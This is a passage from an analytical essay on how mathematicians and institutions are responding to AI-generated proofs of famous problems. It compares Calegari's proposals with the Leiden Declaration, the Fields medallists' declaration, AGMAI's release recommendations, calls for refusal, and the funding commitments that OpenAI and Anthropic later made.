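His argument works better against entrepreneurs than against mathematicians who work with AI. An executive who pays for the computing usually hasn't posed the problem and may not understand the solution. Alpöge, by contrast, spent months guiding Claude, though he says it "far outpaced" him near the end. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give him the $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann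 Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Those rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so someone will have to explain the proof before the institute can award the prize.

"Ours" could also mean "ours to use". Anyone can use a published theorem without permission, so this claim matters mainly before publication. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Peter Woit of Columbia University complained that OpenAI had announced the Yang–Mills proof but shown it only to Gross's group. The company's models had produced the proof on 9 September, almost seven weeks before the announcement.

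The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence called for immediate release. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, it also advised companies not to give selected individuals early access, since this is unfair to everyone else and lets a company benefit from the reputations of the people it picks. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. If AI results belong to everyone, mathematicians have good reason to demand that everyone gets them at the same time.

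Owning a theorem may seem like an odd idea. Karthik C. S. and colleagues describe two views of mathematics: that people invent it, and that they discover something already there. If people discover it, OpenAI has no more right to own a theorem than Calegari does. If they invent it, mathematicians have a better claim, because people created most of the concepts that the models use in their proofs.

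The proposal makes most sense as a claim about duty. Mathematicians would have to maintain the mathematics they inherit, just as people who inherit a house have to maintain it whether or not they admire the builder. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly want mathematicians to move from owning results to looking after a shared culture. Calegari's model is the second proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for which mathematicians have spent decades putting other people's work in order. This duty doesn't depend on who deserves the credit, but if nobody pays for the work, it will fall on whoever is most conscientious.

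### Who would pay for it?

Mathematicians who explain AI proofs without pay help the companies by finding errors and by showing, through their interest, that the results matter. They may also end up paying OpenAI to use its models to understand its proofs. Woit argued in June, in *End of Civilization News*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were publicising mathematical results because hundreds of billions of dollars depended on how investors compared the two companies. Anthropic floated on the stock market in the same week as the Riemann announcement, though Alpöge says that a cynical reading of the timing is wrong. Bumiller reports that Tao fears companies use mathematics mainly to test their models rather than to help science.

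But refusing to explain the proofs would hurt mathematicians more than the companies. A company gets most of its publicity on the day it announces a proof, long before anyone understands it. When Moshkovitz explains the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, other computer scientists gain new tools and some of the attention moves to her. Explaining a proof is a more practical way to keep the glory from entrepreneurs than arguing about who owns the theorem.

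Companies can do some of the work themselves, as Anthropic did when Sernau and his colleagues shortened the Riemann proof. The advisory group also recommended funding for experts who analyse the results. If each of the 372 families of results in the October release took one specialist a month to explain, the job would take 31 years of work and cost roughly $6 million, at $200,000 a year in salary and other costs. Even if it took ten times as long, a large AI company could afford it.

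Finding enough specialists would be harder, because someone who understands percolation can't take over from Moshkovitz. Companies that paid specialists directly could also steer them towards the results that made the companies look best. It would be better for companies to pay into a fund and let mathematicians choose the specialists and the results. The money could support postdocs, who would learn a subject by digesting its new proofs and leave with work that committees had agreed to count.

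Such work has earned people a great deal of credit before. Windows on Theory points out that Euclid and al-Khwarizmi owe much of their fame to organising known results. In his post in Planet Musings, Matt Strassler says that the physicist Julian Schwinger could do enormous calculations with elaborate methods, but Richard Feynman is better known today, partly because he did some of the same calculations in a way that everyone could learn. However, these are some of the most successful explainers in history, and their fame is little help to a postdoc whose next job depends on a hiring committee this year.

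### Will AI explain its own proofs?

A fund for explainers might not be needed for long if AI learns to explain mathematics. In July, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and the maker of 3Blue1Brown discussed why good writing requires a theory of mind (a sense of what another person knows and thinks) that AI still lacks. Someone explaining a proof has to guess where a reader will get lost, which a list of correct steps doesn't show.

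AI is already good at explaining familiar mathematics. On 28 November, the Yale biologist Casey Dunn published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive introduction to the hypothesis that Claude Fable 5.2 had written at his request. Readers can switch primes on one at a time and watch which whole numbers they produce when multiplied together. But many people have explained the zeta function, and a model can learn from all of them. Nobody had yet explained the hard part of the new proof, and even Rubinstein, with three AI systems to help him, had to leave that part unfinished.

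In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante expects AI to make human experts more valuable. He bases this partly on an experiment in which some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards, these readers trusted the news less, including their own paper, but they visited its site more and were more likely to remain subscribers. When it became harder to know what was true, people placed more value on a source that could help.

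The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because people can already use Lean to check which proofs to trust. They still lack understanding, which a model might one day provide more cheaply than a professor. Mathematicians would then have less to explain, but they would still have to learn enough to use the results. Otherwise, it would be hard to call the mathematics theirs in any sense that matters to Calegari.

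## How was the essay received, and what do other mathematicians propose?

News.at reports that Calegari's proposals have set off a wide international discussion, but it names nobody who has replied to him. On 8 November, IT之家 covered his remarks on hiring alongside Steven Strogatz's October comment about charm and American students' demands that professors publish clear rules on using AI. It didn't quote a reply to Calegari either. The essay evidently had readers in Austria and China, but news.at is the only source for the claim that the discussion was wide.

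Some texts that look like responses to Calegari's essay probably weren't. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, by Karthik C. S. and colleagues, went up on Tao's blog a day after the essay, but the blog's time stamps show that Tao last edited both posts on 31 October, before either appeared. After the Riemann proof, the opinion piece in Live Science called for giving less weight to the volume of results and more to judgement. Calegari would agree, but participants in the Harvard summit had already reached a similar view in October, so the piece does not prove his influence.

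Other mathematicians who put forward programmes at the time shared many of Calegari's worries and disagreed with him mostly about who has to act.

### What do the two declarations ask for?

The Leiden Declaration, from June, shares part of its audience with Calegari's essay. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, its recommendations are for mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. The working group asks authors to disclose how they used AI. Its seventh recommendation is that mathematicians support serious science journalism and explain AI-assisted results in public. Collas (2026), a research mathematician, cites it to justify writing about AI instead of getting back to work. Calegari would presumably welcome this recommendation, since he is distressed by how many colleagues can't explain their own work.

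*End of Civilization News* quotes endorsements by two prominent mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard calls the declaration well thought through and thinks mathematicians should be struck by technology companies' sudden interest in their work. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, calls it wonderful and says he thinks about his own ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. Critics often say the declaration doesn't stress the benefits of AI. The number theorist Michael Harris finds this criticism annoying. In *News, rumors, gossip*, from his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he replies that the press has been full of the benefits for years.

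The Fields medallists' declaration is angrier and more directly about companies. Tao published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. It had 25 initial signatories, and press reports later counted 27 and then 28. The signatories discussed it for only a week. Tao regretted that they had not consulted other mathematicians as the Leiden group had, but they thought the matter too urgent to wait.

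The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then studied the methods, gave talks about them and simplified them, until ideally a student could learn the result from a textbook. AI companies, they say, treat the problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions without proper write-ups or citations. The signatories fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground instead of producing new ideas.

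They agree with Calegari that the profession will have to adapt. But they expect the outcome to depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", whereas he would focus on decisions that mathematicians make themselves.

The declaration is angry but contains no list of demands. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the panel that OpenAI consulted before the October release, issued one on 29 September. OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who had also signed the medallists' declaration. The group can advise any AI company but cannot make any company follow its advice.

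In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It also sets out what they should do if they carry on. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

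- find and cite the papers that first introduced its ideas, even if the model rediscovered them independently;
- have a model rewrite it in the style of an ordinary paper;
- disclose the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost; and
- help pay for people to understand it.

There is a good economic case for making companies produce readable manuscripts. OpenAI could have had a model rewrite all 722 October manuscripts once. Because it did not, every mathematician who opens one has to struggle with the same bad writing.

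### Could mathematicians simply refuse?

Max Weinreich and Tasmin Chu would rather not wait for AI companies to behave better. Weinreich argues for "total opposition" to using AI in mathematics. Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, has called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Silicon Reckoner reports that Chu responded to another OpenAI result, the construction of a non-sofic group, with three rules for mathematicians: they should not work for AI companies, should refuse all gifts and partnerships from them, and should use language models for mathematics judiciously or not at all.

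Refusing AI has a practical advantage over the other programmes, because one person can start today without persuading an editor, a dean or a chief executive. It may also put pressure on companies, which benefit when respected experts find errors in their proofs and tell the public why the results matter. If understanding comes from struggling with problems, people who refuse AI will keep struggling with them even if everyone else stops.

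The idea has support in Calegari's own field. In August, Harris attended a conference in Utah for the birthdays of two number theorists, one of them Matt Emerton, Calegari's colleague at Chicago. Students and senior mathematicians there asked Harris, in effect, how to join the resistance. Some agreed with Weinreich, and others were ready for a moratorium. A speaker told Harris that at least five young participants thought colleagues who joined AI companies should be shamed.

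But all four colleagues who had lunch with Harris on 11 August paid for AI services and used them in their research. If people at such a sympathetic gathering are using AI, a moratorium across the whole profession is unlikely to hold. It also wouldn't bind the AI companies, whose models can work on open problems without help from outside mathematicians.

Commenting on Harris's post, a mathematician who appears to work on AI at Google gave another reason to doubt it. In the commenter's experience, almost every paper of appreciable length contains serious mistakes, and AI now catches many of them. Someone who refuses to use AI to prove theorems could still use it to check them, and Chu's third rule allows that.

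Calegari disagrees with this programme more than with either declaration, because he and Weinreich give opposite advice to the same people. He wants mathematicians to use AI to become broader, and his as-if rule gives no credit for avoiding it. Weinreich wants departments to reserve posts for people who avoid it. A department could try both policies at once, but each candidate would still have to decide whether to use AI.

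### Litt on institutions

Daniel Litt's programme is the closest to Calegari's and appeared seven weeks earlier. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. He had argued in an August talk that even with such AI, human understanding and perhaps mathematical progress could stall if academic institutions did not change. His proposals for changing them depend only on the weaker assumption that producing mathematical text has less and less to do with understanding it.

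Litt uses a thought experiment to show why proving theorems can't be the goal. A computer could start from the axioms and derive consequences forever. It could also produce endless open problems by conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Few mathematicians would feel threatened by this. He then supposes that the computer understands its results, explains them beautifully and asks deep questions of its own. People would value its answers, but they would still have to understand them for themselves.

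He therefore cares less about saving journals, arXiv or mathematicians' role as gatekeepers than about what these were meant to support. He wants to keep seminars where people learn together, chance conversations that spark an idea, and students knocking on a professor's door to talk about mathematics.

Litt also agrees with Calegari about the AI companies. Whatever mathematicians think of the companies' conduct, he writes, they need a plan that doesn't depend on AI's abilities disappearing. Even if more considerate people replaced one company's executives, a model could still produce a decent result for a few dollars.

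However, Litt warns against rewarding people for whatever machines currently do badly, such as exposition, asking questions and building theories. Models improve much faster than universities change their rules, so a department might finish rewriting its hiring criteria just as AI caught up. This warning counts against Calegari's proposal that journals select for exposition and ideas.

Calegari's proposal on exposition still makes sense if its purpose is to give readers good explanations, which they will need even when machines can write them, but not if it is meant to provide people with a safe occupation. For hiring, he relies mainly on live conversation, which shows what a candidate understands even if a machine understands it better. Litt's warning is therefore a bigger problem for Calegari's plans for journals than for his plans for hiring.

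Harris objects to Litt's starting point. He thinks the slides for Litt's August talk, at a meeting hosted by OpenAI, reflected Silicon Valley's dim view of what people aspire to. Before accepting a future with superhuman mathematical machines, Harris wants to know who will build and operate them, where, with what power supply, and why. Calegari doesn't address these questions either. A department can reform its hiring without answering them, but neither essay offers much reassurance to mathematicians who worry about AI's effects on democracy or the climate.

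### Mathematics without ego

Karthik C. S. and colleagues ask mathematicians to change their motives. They argue that the problem began before AI, when people came to measure intellectual life by publications, citations and awards. Mathematicians learned to see themselves as collections of productive abilities, and anyone who thinks that way will naturally feel worthless when a machine produces more.

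They don't think people should take refuge in creativity, intuition or taste, because someone who values these only for giving humans an edge over machines is still competing. They ask why the value of a pursuit should depend on being better at it than someone or something else. In their view, mathematics is more like looking for fossils. Finding fossils takes skill and imagination, but they were there already, and their importance doesn't depend on who dug them up.

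The three writers' view is a better answer to Hugo Duminil-Copin than Calegari's history of group theory or new hiring criteria. If he wanted to know how percolation works, he may now be able to find out. The three writers would say that he is hurt only if he also wanted to be the one who found out. That may be true, but it is hard to hear two days after losing the problems he spent his career on, and people who work on one problem for years often need some ambition to keep going.

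Karthik C. S. and colleagues agree with Calegari that a list of results is a poor measure of a mathematician. But Calegari tells experienced colleagues to be more ambitious. He also wants mathematicians to claim the glory for AI's results instead of leaving it to entrepreneurs, whereas Karthik C. S. and colleagues would question why anyone needs it.

Their advice to stop caring about personal standing also gives a hiring committee no basis for choosing one candidate from several hundred, and it is easier for tenured mathematicians to follow than for postdocs.

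### Have the companies changed?

| Programme | Who has to act | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Calegari | Committees, editors and teachers | What earns a job or a publication |
| Leiden Declaration | Mathematicians, institutions and policymakers | Disclosure of AI use and public explanation |
| Fields medallists and AGMAI | Mainly AI companies | How companies test models and release results |
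| Weinreich and Chu | Individual mathematicians | Whether they use AI or deal with AI companies |
| Litt | Academic institutions | Whether institutions serve human understanding |
| Karthik C. S. and colleagues | Individual mathematicians | Why they do mathematics |

Calegari concentrates on hiring, journals and training because mathematicians control them far more than they control trillion-dollar companies. He is surely right about that, but the companies did react quickly to criticism this autumn.

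On 21 September, ten days after the medallists published their declaration, OpenAI announced that it would work with the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company's new model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. According to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, the company cited the declaration and accepted that the criticism showed a need to engage thoughtfully with mathematicians. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, confirms that OpenAI's response to the declaration first prompted the group's creation. The group does not advise OpenAI on how fast its internal work advances.

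OpenAI published the October manuscripts a week after the group issued its recommendations, so it is possible to compare the two:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published 372 families of results from an unreleased model |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | Did better than before in Hector Pasten's view, but not well enough in Calegari's |
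| Write proofs in the style of ordinary papers | Published manuscripts that even experts found hard to read |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with procedures for revisions and citations |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean code for about 42% of the main results |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave a rough total of 4,000 problems but did not name the failures |
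| Fund human understanding through existing non-profit bodies | Gave $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme |

OpenAI followed several of the recommendations in part, so Peter Woit is too harsh when he writes in *Slopocalypse* that the company "completely ignored" them. But it did not meet the group's main request, or one of the easiest. The group had pointed out that language models can greatly improve a first draft, and OpenAI had some of the strongest models.

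The group left it to the mathematical community to assess how well OpenAI had followed its advice. Woit could not understand this, because he thought the group's members were in the best position to judge. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) complained that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from the group while ignoring the group's first request. In September, Hairer had warned that it would be naive to think AI companies would not try to bend the group's words to suit their public relations.

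On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. This funding is the best evidence that pressure works. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the foundation will manage and award the money, partly through an open call for proposals. AGMAI had asked for almost exactly this arrangement, in which an established non-profit decides who gets the money and the companies only pay.

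The Euronews headline *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links the pledge to mathematicians' anger. That is plausible, but Anthropic committed the same amount even though most of the anger that autumn was about OpenAI. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude as well as cash. Both companies also gain if more mathematicians learn to use their products, which is one of the programme's aims.

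The full $15 million is more than twice the roughly $6 million needed for a specialist to spend a month on each family of October results, but it must also pay for workshops on using AI tools and on shared standards. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that the two companies will also give tools and computing to researchers in other basic sciences.

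On 26 October, OpenAI released its model's output on the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, and Woit complained about the omission. Three days later, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London, where many of them criticised AI labs for secrecy and impenetrable papers. According to Hindustan Times, they did not feel the labs were keeping their promises to be more transparent.

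So far, criticism has affected how companies publish results and who pays to make sense of them, but not visibly which problems they attempt or how quickly. Those were the decisions that upset mathematicians in Duminil-Copin's field, and on that point the autumn's events support Calegari's view.

### Is it a choice between the two?

Mathematicians can mostly put pressure on companies and reform their own profession at the same time, which weakens Calegari's argument. Signing a declaration takes little time, so signatories can still serve on hiring committees. Yu Deng, Calegari's colleague at Chicago, signed the medallists' declaration. So did Tao, who later published Calegari's essay and argued in his own slides, *Math 2.0*, that many of the subject's institutions and incentives are built on the assumption that proofs are scarce. The nine members of the advisory group have given more of their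 time, but they are a small part of the profession.

The "we" who control hiring are also less united than the essay implies, since hundreds of departments each control a few posts. But a few executives can change a company's release policy in a week, so a small chance of influencing them may be worth as much effort as a good chance of changing one department's hiring criteria.

Still, a reform that mathematicians carry out themselves is harder for a company to undo. OpenAI can promise transparency in early October and withhold a proof at the end of the month, but it can't make a hiring committee go back to using publication lists.

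Changing the hiring criteria might even influence the companies a little. Woit thinks OpenAI exploited a weakness in mathematicians' incentives, which reward solving open problems although mathematicians really want new understanding. He compares the October release to grabbing as many chips as possible from the table. If committees gave less credit for solutions alone, those solutions would be worth less to mathematicians, but they might be worth just as much to companies, because investors and newspapers don't follow academic hiring criteria. The commenter on Harris's post also says that, in their experience, the frontier labs don't pursue mathematics as a marketing gimmick.

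The two approaches conflict over unpaid work. Calegari wants mathematicians to take up AI's results, organize them and make them their own. If companies can count on that, they have less reason to write readable papers or pay anyone to explain them. Chu's rules would remove that free help, but they would also have mathematicians turn down the Simons money, and tools such as the new construction in the Unique Games proof might go unnoticed in manuscripts that nobody reads.

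Mathematicians could instead agree to study a company's proofs only once it has produced a readable draft, cited earlier work and reported how its model did on comparable problems. AGMAI has already written these conditions, but they would work only if enough specialists kept to them, even when a company announces a proof of a problem they have long wanted to solve.
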